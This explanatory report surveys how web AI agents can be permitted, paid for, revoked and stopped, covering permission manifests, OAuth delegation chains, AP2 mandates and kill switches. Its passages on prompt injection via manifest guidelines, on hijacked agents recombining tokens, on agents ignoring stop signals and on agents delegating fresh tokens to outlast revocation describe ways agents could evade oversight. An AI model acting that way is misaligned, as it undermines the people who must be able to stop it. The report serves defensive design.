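A website can also let the company that filters its traffic decide which agents to admit, for example by following Cloudflare's list of verified agents. With Cloudflare's Pay per Crawl service, a site can answer a recognised crawler with "payment required" and admit it only if its operator agrees to pay. The service sets a price for reading a page but doesn't specify what the crawler may do there.

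### Agent-permissions.json

The permission manifest is a file at a fixed address on the website, and an individual page can link to a separate manifest with its own rules. Each manifest has four fields. *Metadata* gives the version, the date of the last update and the author. *Resource rules* cover particular buttons, links and forms. The other two fields are optional: *action guidelines* describe broader behaviour in ordinary language, and *api* lists any interfaces that agents should use instead of the web pages.

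Each resource rule combines a verb, such as "click_element" or "submit_form", with a selector that picks out part of the page. It then allows or forbids the action, and it may add conditions. An airline could publish this:

```
{
  "metadata": {
    "schema_version": "1.0",
    "last_updated": "2026-12-01",
    "author": "Example Air"
  },
  "resource_rules": [
    {
      "verb": "click_element",
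      "selector": ".hold-seat",
      "allowed": true,
      "modifiers": {
        "rate_limit": { "max_requests": 3, "window_seconds": 3600 }
      }
    },
    {
      "verb": "submit_form",
      "selector": "#payment",
      "allowed": true,
      "modifiers": { "human_in_the_loop": true }
    }
  ],
  "action_guidelines": [
    {
      "directive": "MUST NOT",
      "description": "Hold seats that the passenger does not intend to buy."
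    }
  ],
  "api": [
    {
      "type": "mcp",
      "endpoint": "mcp://air.example/agents",
      "description": "Flight search"
    }
  ]
}
```

If Ana's agent supports the manifest, her booking could go like this:

1. The agent's software downloads the file, checks its format and keeps a copy.
2. It finds the airline's MCP server and uses that to search for flights, which is more reliable than clicking through pages.
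3. It adds the guideline about holding seats to the model's instructions.
4. The model decides to hold seat 14C. Before the click reaches the page, the software that controls the browser looks up the rule for "hold-seat" buttons. This is the first hold in an hour, so the click goes through. The software would block a fourth.
5. The model fills in the payment form. The rule requires a person, so the software pauses and asks Ana.

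In steps 4 and 5, ordinary program code in the browser enforces the rules, so a confused or hijacked model can't override them. The operator, however, can switch the check off. The guideline in step 3 is even weaker, because it works only if the model follows it.

*Permission Manifests for Web Agents* describes two working prototypes. One is a Python library that reads the manifest file and applies its rules. The other crawls a website and turns its owner's plain instructions, such as "don't let agents register an account", into rules for particular buttons. The prototypes make it plausible that engineers can adopt the manifest with little effort, but they don't show whether operators would obey it.

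The main reason to expect some compliance is self-interest, since an agent that follows the rules should meet fewer blocks and puzzles. If popular toolkits apply the manifest by default, a developer would also have to choose to ignore it. But a website can reward compliance only if it can tell which agents comply. An agent that looks like an ordinary customer may already avoid the blocks, so it has less to gain from complying.

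A manifest can also be used for prompt injection, because its guidelines are text that a stranger writes for a language model to read. A dishonest shop could write that agents MUST choose the extended warranty. Agents should therefore treat the file as untrusted, and Ana's instructions must take priority over anything in it that would spend her money.

The manifest would probably not have prevented Amazon's disputes. It is much better suited to shops that earn money when an agent buys something than to sites that depend on human attention, and Amazon is both. Amazon could publish a file that forbids every action, but it had already asked Perplexity and Meta directly to stay out.

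### Limits that don't depend on spotting the agent

A website that can't tell Ana from her agent can still limit what anyone does in her account. Loosemore proposes attaching the controls to the action: a spending cap, a fresh confirmation, a receipt and a way to undo it.

Ana could set a $500 spending limit in her airline account. The airline would enforce it much as a bank enforces a capped card, even against a thief who had logged in as Ana. The limit is useless if the agent can log in as Ana and raise it, so any increase needs her confirmation. Muse protects purchases differently, by shopping with a generated single-use card. This stops a stolen card number from being used for a second purchase, but it doesn't prevent a bad first purchase.

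The confirmation has to reach Ana through a channel that the agent doesn't control. An emailed code would fail with an agent such as Muse, which can work in the user's mailbox. A prompt in the airline's phone app that needs her fingerprint would be much harder for the agent to answer. Infosecurity Magazine suggests letting agents research, compare prices and draft orders alone, but having a person approve payments, delivery addresses and changes to login details. The list should be short because people who see constant prompts stop reading them.

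A receipt lets Ana see what happened while she can still act on it. It should list the flight, seat, total and time, and a signature from the airline would make later edits detectable. It can show what someone bought through Ana's account and whether she confirmed the purchase, but not whether she or her software chose the seat.

To make purchases reversible, the airline could offer a short period in which Ana can cancel for free. An agent could abuse this by reserving seats it never pays for, so the airline would also want to limit the number of unpaid seats per account. That limit would deal with the runaway seat agent without the airline ever having to work out that it is an agent. (If the agent spread its holds over many accounts, the airline would need another limit.)

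These controls inconvenience people who never use agents, such as Ana's neighbour, who has to confirm his purchases too. They would answer some of Amazon's worries about unsafe purchases, but they do little to control what agents read and would not answer its complaints that Muse collects account data and bypasses personalised pages.

### The W3C's paper on the web and AI

Le Hegaret (2026) cites June 2026 data from the security company HUMAN in *W3C and the State of the Web in the AI Era*, a discussion paper for the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops web standards. About 79% of agent visits landed on product and search pages, and only 2.3% on checkout and payment pages. These figures suggest that limits on purchases, such as a confirmation at checkout, would affect few visits, though these are the ones in which an agent can spend money. Online shops received 43.8% of agent traffic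 and travel sites 13.5%. Perplexity's Comet alone generated 47.6% of agent traffic, which helps explain why Amazon pursued it first.

DataDome found that AI accounted for 1.7% of all requests on its network in June 2026, up 82% in a year. Ruishu Information, a Chinese security provider, put traffic from AI agents alone at 8–12%, up from less than 1% in early 2025. Le Hegaret warns that these figures are not directly comparable, because each company measures different traffic on its own network, and that they underrepresent Asia-Pacific. The figures probably also miss agents that pass for ordinary customers, and DataDome's June data predate Muse.

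Le Hegaret finished the paper on 20 October 2026 for discussion at the W3C's annual meeting, so its recommendations are early proposals, not standards. They include drawing up requirements for agents alongside those for users, and giving work to the W3C's security and privacy groups. He is concerned that users may not meaningfully consent to what their agents do, including when an agent shares too much about them. He wants browsers and agents to work together in a way that properly handles consent, delegation, privacy and liability.

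He also doubts that there will ever be as many MCP servers as websites. He argues that companies keep relying on their websites partly because a person can already intervene in the browser. That is a good reason to put approvals in the browser, but the major AI companies now supply browsers for their agents or ways to control one. If Muse asks Ana to confirm a purchase and the airline doesn't ask her itself, the airline depends on Meta's software for her answer, just as it depends on her host in MCP.

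## Delegation credentials and payment mandates: stating what a person allowed

A delegation credential is a signed statement of what a person has allowed a particular agent to do. It would let the airline check Ana's permission without relying on the word of her agent's operator. Payment mandates are delegation credentials for purchases.

### Three tokens for one delegation

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, by Tobin South and colleagues, builds the statement from three tokens:

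- The user's ID token describes Ana. Her OpenID provider, the company she logs in with, issues and signs it, as it already does when she uses that login on a website.
- The agent's ID token describes the agent. It can hold a unique identifier and details such as the agent's abilities, limitations and links to other AI systems.
- The delegation token authorises this agent to act for Ana. It refers to the other two tokens, for example by their hashes, and can set limits on what the agent may do. It should also give an expiry time or an address where services can check for revocation. Ana signs it.

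To set this up, Ana logs in to her provider, registers the agent there and signs the delegation token. The agent's vendor could handle the registration in the background. When the agent wants to book, the airline checks the signatures, compares the hashes and reads the limits. If someone presents Ana's delegation token together with another agent's ID token, the hashes don't match and the airline refuses. A thief who copied all three tokens would pass these checks, so the airline should also require the agent to sign its request with the agent's own key.

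Details about an agent can matter as much as its name. South and colleagues imagine a doctor whose agent logs in to a telemedicine portal with the doctor's ordinary credentials. The agent can read only text, so it diagnoses the patient without using a specialist's video assessment in the records, and nobody notices the standard caveat it adds. If the agent's token had listed that it could read only text, the portal could have asked a person to review the video.

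This design may require Ana to sign in separately for each service her agent uses, and it could let her OpenID provider see which services those are. An alternative is the W3C's verifiable credentials, signed statements that the agent can show to a service without going through one central provider. The agent can also reveal only the parts the service needs. But OpenID Connect already has well-tested software for refreshing and revoking tokens, which developers would have to rebuild for verifiable credentials. South and colleagues expect a mixture of the two to be the most practical.

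### From Ana's sentence to enforceable rules

How useful a delegation token is depends on the limits it contains. Ana would write those limits in everyday language, which ordinary program code can't enforce. Code can enforce limits written in a structured permission language such as XACML. These languages work well for resources, such as "may read this calendar but not change it", but badly for open-ended tasks, such as "find me a sensible flight".

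South and colleagues therefore recommend basing permissions on structured rules about resources and using the natural-language instruction as additional guidance. In their example, a user allows an agent to read and write the directories about "projectAlpha" but not those with financial information. A language model turns this into a policy that lists the project's directories and denies access to "financials2023". The user then reviews the policy, corrects it if necessary and approves it.

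This step can fail in several ways:

- The model may mistranslate. "At most $500" could mean the fare alone or the fare with seat and baggage. In the projectAlpha example, a folder called "invoices" might slip through.
- Ana may miss the error. The more rules there are, the harder it is to compare them with what she asked for.
- An attacker may influence the translation. Planted text could make the model write broader rules than Ana wanted. Keeping the translation separate from the agent's other conversations makes this harder but not impossible.
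- The rules may go out of date. If somebody adds a "financials2024" folder next month, a rule that names only "financials2023" doesn't protect it.
- The service may not enforce the rules. A spending limit that the airline never reads is only a signal.

South and colleagues leave testing such translations to future work. They also suggest a middle category, in which the agent must ask the user about anything that the rules neither allow nor forbid. This catches some gaps but prompts the user more often.

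The same translation problem occurs when one agent hires another. Ana's agent could send her limits to the seat agent in plain language, and the seat agent could reply with a structured interpretation, such as "may book one seat on this flight for at most $30". Ana or her agent would then approve it. If her agent approves it, one language model is checking another's interpretation, and Ana may never see any mistake.

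### How OAuth records who acts for whom

*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, 2020), an IETF standard published in January 2020, lets a program ask the authorization server to swap one token for another. This gives OAuth a way to show the airline that the seat agent is acting for Ana, which a shared access token can't do.

The seat agent sends the server Ana's token and a token of its own. The server can then respond in two ways. With impersonation, the new token names only Ana, and the airline sees no agent at all. With delegation, it also names the agent in a field called "act", for actor:

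```
{
  "sub": "ana",
  "aud": "https://air.example",
  "scope": "seats:book",
  "act": {
    "sub": "seat-agent",
    "act": { "sub": "anas-agent" }
  }
}
```

Here "sub" is the person, the outer "act" is the agent calling now, and the inner "act" is the agent before it. The airline can see the whole delegation chain and could allow the seat agent to book seats but not change flights.

The airline shouldn't base its decision on the inner entries, because prior actors "remain informational only", according to an earlier version of an IETF draft on the subject. The standard also doesn't specify how servers preserve and check the chain from one exchange to the next. If a server checks Ana's token and the agent's token separately, but not whether they belong to the same task, a hijacked seat agent might combine tokens from two customers' bookings, and the server would then sign a record of a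 delegation that never happened.

The IETF's OAuth working group has received several proposals for repairs. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) defines six profiles, or sets of rules, for keeping the chain intact. Three are "declared" and three "verified", and each group offers full, partial or actor-only disclosure. The airline would see every agent in the chain under full disclosure, but only the seat agent under actor-only disclosure. Less disclosure protects the privacy of Ana and her agent's operator, but gives the airline less information for its decision. A related IETF draft, *SPICE-ACTOR-CHAINS* (2026), applies the same six profiles to systems that use MCP and A2A.

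*OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) addresses the lack of a consistent way to represent delegation and the actor's entity type across the several kinds of OAuth token that can carry the actor field. If one company's server labels the seat agent as an AI agent and another's doesn't, the airline can't apply one rule to tokens from both.

The IETF's WIMSE group works on how a running program proves its identity across several systems, which could supply a reliable name for the actor field. When they came out, the drafts on actor chains and actor profiles were individual submissions that no working group had adopted. Another individual draft, on transaction tokens for agents, would pass details of the user and the agents along a chain of calls. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, point out that the draft doesn't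 keep a running balance, so the airline can't use it to find out how much of Ana's $500 is left.

### Attenuation and the shared budget

Attenuation is the rule that authority may shrink but never grow as it passes down a delegation chain. Suppose Ana's agent, the parent, has scope *S*, expiry time *E* and remaining budget *R*. It passes some of this authority to *n* other agents, its children. Child *i* receives scope *Sᵢ* and expiry *Eᵢ*, and spends *xᵢ*. Attenuation then requires:

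- Scope: *Sᵢ* ⊆ *S* for every child. No child may do anything that the parent may not do.
- Expiry: *Eᵢ* ≤ *E* for every child. No child's authority outlasts the parent's.
- Budget: *x₁* + *x₂* + … + *xₙ* ≤ *R*. The children together may not spend more than the parent has left.

Signed tokens can enforce the scope and expiry rules without any contact between services. Ana signs a token that allows her agent to search, book and choose seats until Friday, and that names the agent's public key. Her agent adds a block that allows the seat agent to choose seats until Wednesday, and signs it with the matching private key. The airline checks both signatures and compares the two permissions. If the added block also allowed flight changes, the airline would refuse a change because Ana never gave her agent that permission. *Bounded Agents* (2026) moves the calculation of scope from the agents to outside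 infrastructure, which computes each child agent's scope as the overlap between the parent's scope and what the child's role needs.

The budget rule is different because checking each token separately doesn't limit total spending. Suppose Ana's agent sends one agent to airline A and another to airline B, each with a valid token for up to $500. Neither limit is higher than Ana's. Both agents find a $500 fare and buy it at the same moment. Ana has now spent $1,000, even though each airline checked the signatures, scope, expiry time and price.

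A better signature scheme would not help, because airline A receives exactly the same token and request whether or not airline B has sold a ticket. If A accepts the purchase when B has sold nothing, it must also accept it when B has just sold a $500 ticket. The same is true for B. Zhu and Wang prove more generally that if services are out of contact and nobody has divided the money between them in advance, keeping it spendable at all of them risks overspending.

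Some token designs leave this job to other software. *AIP* (2026), a proposed identity protocol for agents that use MCP and A2A, has a budget field that sets a ceiling for each token, but the service that checks the token doesn't track what the agent has already spent. AIP records the actual cost afterwards, which helps an auditor discover the $1,000 but doesn't prevent it.

One solution is for Ana's agent to divide the money in advance, giving each child agent $250, so that neither needs to contact the other. But then neither can buy a $300 ticket, even though Ana has $500 to spend. Someone also has to check that the shares total no more than $500, because an airline that sees one child's $250 token can't tell whether the other's is for $250 or $500.

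*Token Budgets* (2026) catalogues 63 cases of AI agents overrunning their budgets and shows how a programming language can do this bookkeeping. In its Rust code, splitting a budget uses up the original, and the compiler rejects any code that would spend the original again. This protects against mistakes inside one program but does not bind a seat agent that another company wrote.

The other solution is a shared running total. If both agents have to pay through Ana's bank, the bank approves the first $500 ticket and declines the second. It must check the balance and set the money aside in a single step, or it could approve two simultaneous requests against the same $500. *Provable Authority* (2026) proposes such a step for transactions by people, organisations and agents. Its protocol reserves the amount against both the single-purchase limit and the total limit before issuing a single-use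 credential. A drawback of a running total is that nobody can buy anything while the bank is unreachable.

Lost messages make even a running total hard to keep. Suppose the bank sets aside $470 for a ticket and the airline's reply never arrives. If the bank assumes after a minute that the purchase failed and releases the money, Ana's agent may buy another $470 ticket while the first purchase goes through, bringing her spending to $940.

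Zhu and Wang's answer is to keep the money set aside until there is proof of what happened. Their ledger sorts every dollar into one of six categories, which must always add up to the original budget:

available + in transit + reserved + quarantined + committed + forfeited = issued

Money is "quarantined" while the outcome of a purchase is unknown. In Ana's case, $470 would be in quarantine and $30 available. A signed receipt moves the $470 to "committed", and reliable proof that no purchase took place makes it available again. If no proof comes, the system can write the money off as "forfeited", so Ana could end up with $30 to spend and no ticket. Zhu and Wang checked the design with formal proofs, model checking and experiments in which they deliberately crashed two cooperating processes. They have not tested it in a real deployment, and the design protects the budget only if every payment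 goes through a trusted gateway.

### What Ana signs under the Agent Payments Protocol

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 and has since donated it to the FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys. According to the *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, AP2 assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection and treats every AI agent, including the user's own, as a potential attacker.

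The protocol uses two signed documents. The checkout mandate authorises the purchase of particular goods and goes to the merchant. The payment mandate authorises the payment and goes to the companies that handle the money. (Constellation Research's *Google's Agent Payments Protocol fleshes out AI agent commerce* describes the original version, which called its documents the intent mandate and the cart mandate.)

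If Ana is present, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* has her approve the exact purchase:

1. Her agent puts together an order for a $470 flight. The airline signs the order and sends it to the agent.
2. The agent prepares both mandates and passes them to a "trusted surface", such as a wallet app. Ordinary program code has to control this screen, not a language model.
3. The screen shows Ana the flight and the price. She approves, for example with her fingerprint, and the screen's software signs the mandates.
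4. The agent sends the payment mandate to the credential provider, which could be Ana's digital wallet. The provider checks it and returns a payment token.
5. The agent sends the payment token and the checkout mandate to the airline. The airline checks the signature and compares the hash in the mandate with the hash of the order it signed.
6. The airline's payment processor checks that the payment belongs to this order. The airline and the processor then return signed receipts.

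If someone adds the $60 seat after step 3, the hash no longer matches and the airline must refuse. The payment companies see the amount and the airline's name but only a hash of the order, so they don't learn where Ana is flying.

Either Ana or the operator, the company behind her agent, can sign the mandates. In one model, Ana holds a digital credential from an issuer that the airline trusts and signs the mandates with her own key. In the other, the operator shows her the purchase and then signs with the operator's key. The second model is easier to set up, but the airline again relies on the operator's word that Ana agreed, although that word is now in writing. The operator must also keep its key where the agent can't access it.

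### Purchases while the user is away

If Ana wants her agent to wait for a cheaper fare and buy it while she is asleep, she signs "open" mandates, which contain conditions instead of a finished order. They also contain the agent's public key, so nobody else can use them. When the agent finds a suitable flight, it signs "closed" mandates for that order and presents them with the open ones. The airline and the payment companies check that the order meets the conditions.

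| Ana's condition | AP2 constraint | Who has to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Only from these airlines | Allowed merchants | The airline |
| One of these flights | Line items | The airline |
| At most $500 for this payment | Amount range | The credential provider and, where involved, the card network |
| At most $500 over several payments | Budget, with a rule on repeat payments | The same, using a running total |
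| Payment by Friday | Execution date | The same |

A company that doesn't recognise a condition must treat it as unmet. It can then ask Ana to come back and approve the exact order. A merchant can also insist on this if Ana's conditions are too vague.

The documentation defines the amount range in whole cents, but one of its examples gives a maximum of 100.50. A developer who copied the example might set a limit a hundred times too low, and one who read a limit in cents as dollars would make it a hundred times too high.

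AP2 faces the shared-budget problem too. A malicious agent could use one open mandate to sign for tickets at two airlines. The specification forbids an agent to present a second purchase under the same mandate unless it has received a receipt rejecting the first. But this rule relies on the agent to comply, and AP2 treats the agent as a potential attacker. The documentation suggests putting the agent's key behind ordinary program code that checks each mandate before signing it, which would stop a hijacked model but not a dishonest operator. Credential providers, networks and payment processors may reject overlapping mandates but are not required to. Requiring them to do so would be safer, because the agent does not control them.

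AP2 does not cover the seat agent either, because passing mandates from one shopping agent to another is outside the scope of version 0.2. Ana's agent therefore has no standard way to pass on $30 of its spending authority.

### The evidence in a dispute

An AP2 purchase leaves four documents: the checkout mandate, the payment mandate and a receipt for each. An investigator recomputes the hash of the order and checks that both mandates refer to it and that each receipt refers to the right mandate. If they all match, nobody can later change the seat number or the price without detection.

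The result of the dispute over the $530 booking would depend on what Ana signed. If she approved an order that included the $60 seat, the airline can produce her signature. If she approved only the $470 flight, the airline should have refused the larger order. If she was away and had signed an open mandate with a $500 maximum, her credential provider should have declined the payment.

AP2 doesn't specify how long anyone must keep these documents or how a dispute should proceed. Ana's bank may hold the payment mandate but not the checkout mandate, which stays with the airline and the agent. The specification states that an automatic way to retrieve the checkout mandate would be very useful, but doesn't define one.

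### Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol

Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol has a narrower purpose than Cloudflare's similarly named Trusted Agent Delegation. *Provable Authority* describes it as a way to authenticate agents to merchants, so it helps an airline identify the agent at the checkout. AP2 focuses on what the user allowed and leaves other protocols to decide which agents a merchant trusts. The two could work together, because a recognised agent can still overspend and an unknown agent can carry a valid mandate. Visa, Mastercard and Ant International have also begun a common "Know-Your-Agent" framework to identify and verify agents across payment systems, according to The New Indian Express' *AI agents move closer to UPI payments as India builds authorisation framework*.

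### India's paused protocol

The National Payments Corporation of India (NPCI) runs UPI, the country's dominant digital payment network. In July 2026, *India may allow agentic AI-led UPI transactions under new NPCI protocol* (Kawale, 2026) reported that NPCI was developing a protocol to register, verify and authorise AI agents that make UPI payments. NPCI would log the agents' transactions but would not see what they bought.

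The protocol was to build on two existing UPI tools, according to *India prepares agentic payments rollout on UPI network* (Apetrei, 2026), which relays a Reuters report based on unnamed sources. UPI Circle lets an account holder delegate payments to a second user. Reserve Pay lets a customer set money aside for several later payments, and banks were limiting the reserve to about $105 for up to 90 days. Reserve Pay would do much to solve the shared-budget problem, because several agents drawing on the same reserve could not together spend more than it contains.

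NPCI had planned to launch the protocol at a conference in Mumbai on 10 September. The evening before, it told the industry that the launch was on hold pending clearance from the Reserve Bank of India, the central bank. Kawale (2026), in *UPI's AI protocol temporarily on hold as NPCI builds safeguards*, attributes this to five unnamed people, and NPCI did not answer his questions. The open issues were user protection, liability when an agent goes rogue, and governance standards for such technology. One of his sources said that existing rules were written for human users and that agents that start and authorise payments need their own enforceable guidelines. NPCI expected to work on these concerns for a few months and then seek approval again.

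The pause doesn't show that the protocol was technically unsound. A registry can identify the agent and a reserved sum can cap the loss, but neither determines whether Ana, her bank or the agent's operator pays for a mistake.

### A valid permission doesn't prove understanding

If Ana's agent wrote 15 December into a mandate instead of 8 December and she approved it without noticing, the mandate would not prevent the booking for the wrong Tuesday. A mandate is evidence that Ana, or a company acting for her, approved certain conditions, so AP2's phrase "deterministic, non-repudiable proof of intent" is too strong. The mandate could even count against her in a dispute, since the wrong date appears above her signature.

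Ana has the best chance of catching such a mistake before she signs. When she won't be present for the purchase, AP2 requires the agent to repeat what it thinks she wants, and she has to confirm it. She has a fair chance of noticing the mistake if the screen shows "Tuesday 15 December", but not if it shows only a flight number. Storing her original sentence with the mandate would also help an investigator tell a misreading from a change of mind, but AP2 has no standard field for it, and her instructions may contain things she doesn't want the airline to read.

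Even correct conditions leave the agent with choices. If Ana sets only a date and a $500 limit, a $499 flight with two long stopovers satisfies both. She could list the flights she would accept, but she would have to do much of the searching herself. As she gives the agent more freedom, her permission becomes less useful for judging whether it chose well.

*SoK* (2026), a survey of payments between agents on blockchains, explains that systems usually authorize each transaction separately. An agent can therefore exceed what its user intended by repeating valid purchases or splitting them into smaller ones. Several agents working together can do the same while each stays within its own limit. A standing permission can also remain in force after the circumstances behind it change. If Ana allows twelve monthly payments of up to $200 for trips to a client and loses the client in March, the mandate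 still permits the remaining payments.

The objection is right about understanding, but mandates can still limit the damage. In the monthly example, Ana can lose at most 12 × $200 = $2,400, or $1,000 if she also sets a total budget of $1,000 and her credential provider tracks the total spent. These limits protect against financial loss better than against other kinds of harm. A $90 ticket for the wrong day is well within the limit, but it could make her miss a job interview.

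Who should pay for a misunderstanding is less clear. Under the legal doctrine of apparent authority, a person can be responsible for an agent's actions if an outsider could reasonably believe that the person had authorised them. South and colleagues say it is uncertain how courts will apply such doctrines to AI agents. They also describe a uniform law, adopted by 49 US states, that can give relief to people who make an error while dealing with an automated system that offers no reasonable way to correct it. That law would help Ana if she mistyped a date on the airline's website, but it applies less clearly when her own agent made the error and she approved it.

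## Stop signals: cancelling tasks, revoking access and suspending agents

Even a carefully written permission may have to end early. Suppose the seat agent has gone wrong and is holding and releasing seats every second. There are four ways to stop it, and different people control them:

| Way to stop it | Who can do it | Who has to cooperate | What keeps running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancel the task | Usually the client that gave the task, here Ana's agent | The agent or service doing the task | The agent's other tasks and any work it has passed on |
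| Revoke a credential | Ana, or whoever issued the credential | Every service that accepts the credential | The agent, with any other credentials it holds |
| Suspend the agent | The operator, or the company whose machines it runs on | Nobody else, if the operator can find every copy | Orders already placed and agents that other companies run |
| Block its traffic | The airline, or the company that filters its traffic | Nobody else, if the airline can recognise the traffic | The agent, at every other service |

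Cancelling a task gives the agent a chance to finish tidily, but MCP and A2A both allow the receiving side to carry on in some cases. Revoking a credential doesn't need the agent's consent, but the airline has to learn that the credential is no longer valid.

Suspending an agent acts directly on its software. Microsoft's *Securing MCP* describes a control layer with kill switches that immediately terminate an agent if it breaks the rules. Such a switch has no effect on a payment agent that another company runs.

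The airline can block traffic on its own authority. Blocking a signing key stops only the requests signed with that key, but blocking a network address may also shut out other customers who share the address.

### How many calls still succeed

A service that checks only a token's signature and expiry time cannot tell that Ana has revoked it. Suppose an agent makes *r* calls a second, its token has *L* seconds left, and a notice of the revocation takes *p* seconds to reach the service. The service stops accepting the token when it expires or when the notice arrives, whichever comes first. The number of calls that still succeed is therefore at most

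*r* × min(*L*, *p*).

An agent that makes 2 calls a second can make 1,200 calls with a new 600-second token if no revocation notice arrives. If a notice arrives after 5 seconds, the agent can make only 10.

CyberDefenders' *What Is CAEP (Continuous Access Evaluation)?* gives an example with a token that lasts much longer. An attacker steals an access token at 09:00, the user reports it at 09:15, and the IT department disables the account at 09:20. The attacker keeps reading mail until 14:00 because the mail service still accepts the token. At 2 calls a second, the attacker would make 33,600 calls after the account was disabled. Notifying the mail service 5 seconds after the account was disabled would have cut these to 10, but the attacker would still have made 2,400 calls in the 20 minutes before that.

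If several agents hold their own tokens, their calls add up:

*r₁* × min(*L₁*, *p₁*) + *r₂* × min(*L₂*, *p₂*) + … + *rₙ* × min(*Lₙ*, *pₙ*).

One overlooked agent can account for most of the calls that succeed after a stop signal. Suppose the seat agent runs as forty copies, each with a new 600-second token and making 2 calls a second. If a 5-second notice covers all forty, at most 400 calls succeed. If it misses one copy, up to 1,590 succeed, 1,200 from the missed copy and 390 from the other thirty-nine.

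Agents can also delegate work to new agents before the notice arrives. If the seat agent gives a helper a new 600-second token just before its own expires, the helper can work for another ten minutes and then pass a new token to another helper in the same way. The expiry rule of attenuation prevents this by requiring a helper's token to expire no later than its parent's.

The formula counts calls, which is a poor measure of harm. Ten searches cost the airline almost nothing, whereas ten bookings at $470 cost Ana $4,700. For purchases, a fast stop works best with a spending cap that her bank enforces.

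### Shared signals: how one company tells another

If the airline issued the token itself, it can look up the revocation in its own records. The delay is harder to shorten when Ana logs in through another company, because that company has to notify every service where she is using the login. The OpenID Foundation (2025), which maintains OpenID Connect, approved three final specifications for these notices in September 2025. The Shared Signals Framework covers how the notices are delivered, the Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP) covers changes to sessions, and RISC covers account security.

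Slides from the FOSDEM conference explain the basic terms. A transmitter, such as Ana's login company, sends security events. A receiver, such as the airline, subscribes to a stream of them. To stop the seat agent, the two companies would do the following:

1. In advance, the airline creates a stream at the login company and chooses how it wants to receive events. With push delivery, the login company sends each event as it happens. With polling, the airline asks for new events from time to time.
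2. Ana tells the login company to disconnect the seat agent.
3. The login company puts a "session-revoked" event in a signed message and delivers it to the airline.
4. The airline checks the signature, acknowledges the message and ends the session.

In simplified form, the message could look like this:

```
{
  "iss": "https://login.example",
  "aud": "https://air.example",
  "iat": 1796119200,
  "sub_id": { "format": "opaque", "id": "seat-agent-session-7" },
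  "events": {
    "session-revoked": {
      "event_timestamp": 1796119195,
      "initiating_entity": "user",
      "reason_admin": { "en": "Customer disconnected this agent" }
    }
  }
}
```

The two numbers are times in seconds. Here the login company issued the message 5 seconds after the revocation. *OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0* (Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, 2025) gives sample messages in which the gap is 168 seconds, long enough for 336 calls at 2 calls a second. The samples are only illustrations, but polling can easily cause a real delay. An airline that polls once a minute may allow another 120 calls.

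CAEP applies to "human or robotic users", so it can cover agents. If the subject of a message is one session, only that session ends, but if the message identifies only Ana, every session that matches her ends, including her work agent's and perhaps her own. CAEP also lets the login company report milder events than revocation, such as a rise in a subject's risk level to "HIGH" or a change to a detail in a token. The airline could respond by allowing searches but no purchases.

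*CAEP Interoperability Profile 1.0* (Tulshibagwale, Deshpande and Schreiber, 2026), a companion document still in draft in July 2026, specifies the minimum that products need to work together. Senders must sign every event, and receivers can request a test event to check that a stream still works. Without such tests, the airline couldn't tell whether it had received no events because there were none to send or because the connection had broken. But a product can conform to the profile without supporting session revocation, because it needs to support only one of three uses. For events other than tests, the only subject formats that everyone must support are an email address and an account identifier. A basic receiver may therefore be unable to single out the seat agent unless the agent has its own account.

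Adoption is growing but incomplete. WorkOS reports that the identity company Okta offers a CAEP transmitter to some customers and that Google Workspace is testing a receiver in a closed beta. Keycloak, an open-source login system, added an experimental transmitter in May 2026, but its receiver was unfinished. Alex Olivier writes on the OpenID Foundation's website that the foundation's working group is extending both the framework and CAEP to agents.

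### Permissions that lapse unless renewed

A revocation notice can get lost, and the sender has to know which services need it. A permission that expires on its own avoids both problems. Suppose Ana's login company gives her agent tokens that last 60 seconds, so the agent's software requests a new one every minute. When Ana presses "stop", the login company refuses the next request. If the agent makes 2 calls a second, at most 120 more calls succeed, even if no service receives a notice.

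However, an agent with a one-minute token depends on constant contact with the login company. One agent needs 1,440 renewals a day and forty copies need 57,600. If the login company is unreachable for more than a minute, all its customers' agents stop, including those in the middle of a purchase. Longer-lasting tokens cause fewer interruptions but let an agent keep working for longer after its access is revoked. The CAEP interoperability draft sets a 60-minute limit for "short-lived" tokens, though it applies this definition to the tokens that receivers use to manage their streams. An agent with a 60-minute token could make 7,200 calls at 2 a second before the token expired.

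Automatic renewal also does nothing about a fault that nobody has noticed. Hemingway (2026), in *Four experiments in AI agent kill switches*, retells a developer's account of four research agents that ran for eleven days while passing every health check. Two of them were sending each other messages in a loop, which the owner discovered only from a $47,000 invoice. A token that renewed itself every minute would have stayed valid throughout. If renewal had required a person to check the running cost once a day, the loop would probably have ended on the second day.

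Short-lived tokens make a stop take effect quickly once someone has decided on it, while daily approval requires someone to decide each day whether the agent should continue. Ana could combine them by letting software renew her agent's token every minute and approving the trip itself once a day.

### Why a stop sent to the agent is weaker

A message telling the seat agent to stop is only a signal, and the agent may not act on it. The agent may be busy with a long call, a planted instruction may have caused the model to ignore such messages, or the operator may have switched the feature off. The airline's token check is an enforcement point, so it still works in all three cases.

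Hemingway's first experiment falls between the two. He wrote a simple agent that calls a pretend paid tool about five times a second and never finishes, then added a 50-step limit and a flag that the program checks before each call. If somebody turns the flag on, the program halts before its next call. The language model can't override this check because ordinary code performs it, but that code is part of the agent's own program, and a developer could remove it.

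Hemingway's example kill switch has two weaknesses. The agent keeps running if the flag is missing, although his article recommends that it stop. He also stores the flag in an environment variable, a setting of which each running program has its own copy. The agent's program could change its copy, but a supervisor outside the program normally couldn't. For real use, Hemingway recommends a shared database or a similar external service, which solves the second problem if the agent has no permission to write to it.

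Uchibeke (2026) argues for checking each tool call before it runs, because later reviews come too late. His Open Agent Passport intercepts the call and compares it with a written policy before letting it proceed. The newsletter Resilient Cyber similarly argues that every agent must eventually act on some outside system, and that rules can work reliably there because the check is separate from the model's reasoning. Such checks cover only the actions that pass through them.

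Sending the agent a stop signal is still useful, because an enforcement point can refuse a request but can't tell the agent to save its work. The airline could ask the operator to end the task, wait 30 seconds, and then revoke the token. At 2 calls a second, the agent could make up to 60 more calls during the wait, so this approach suits a change of plan better than an attack.

### ICON: a list of what is missing

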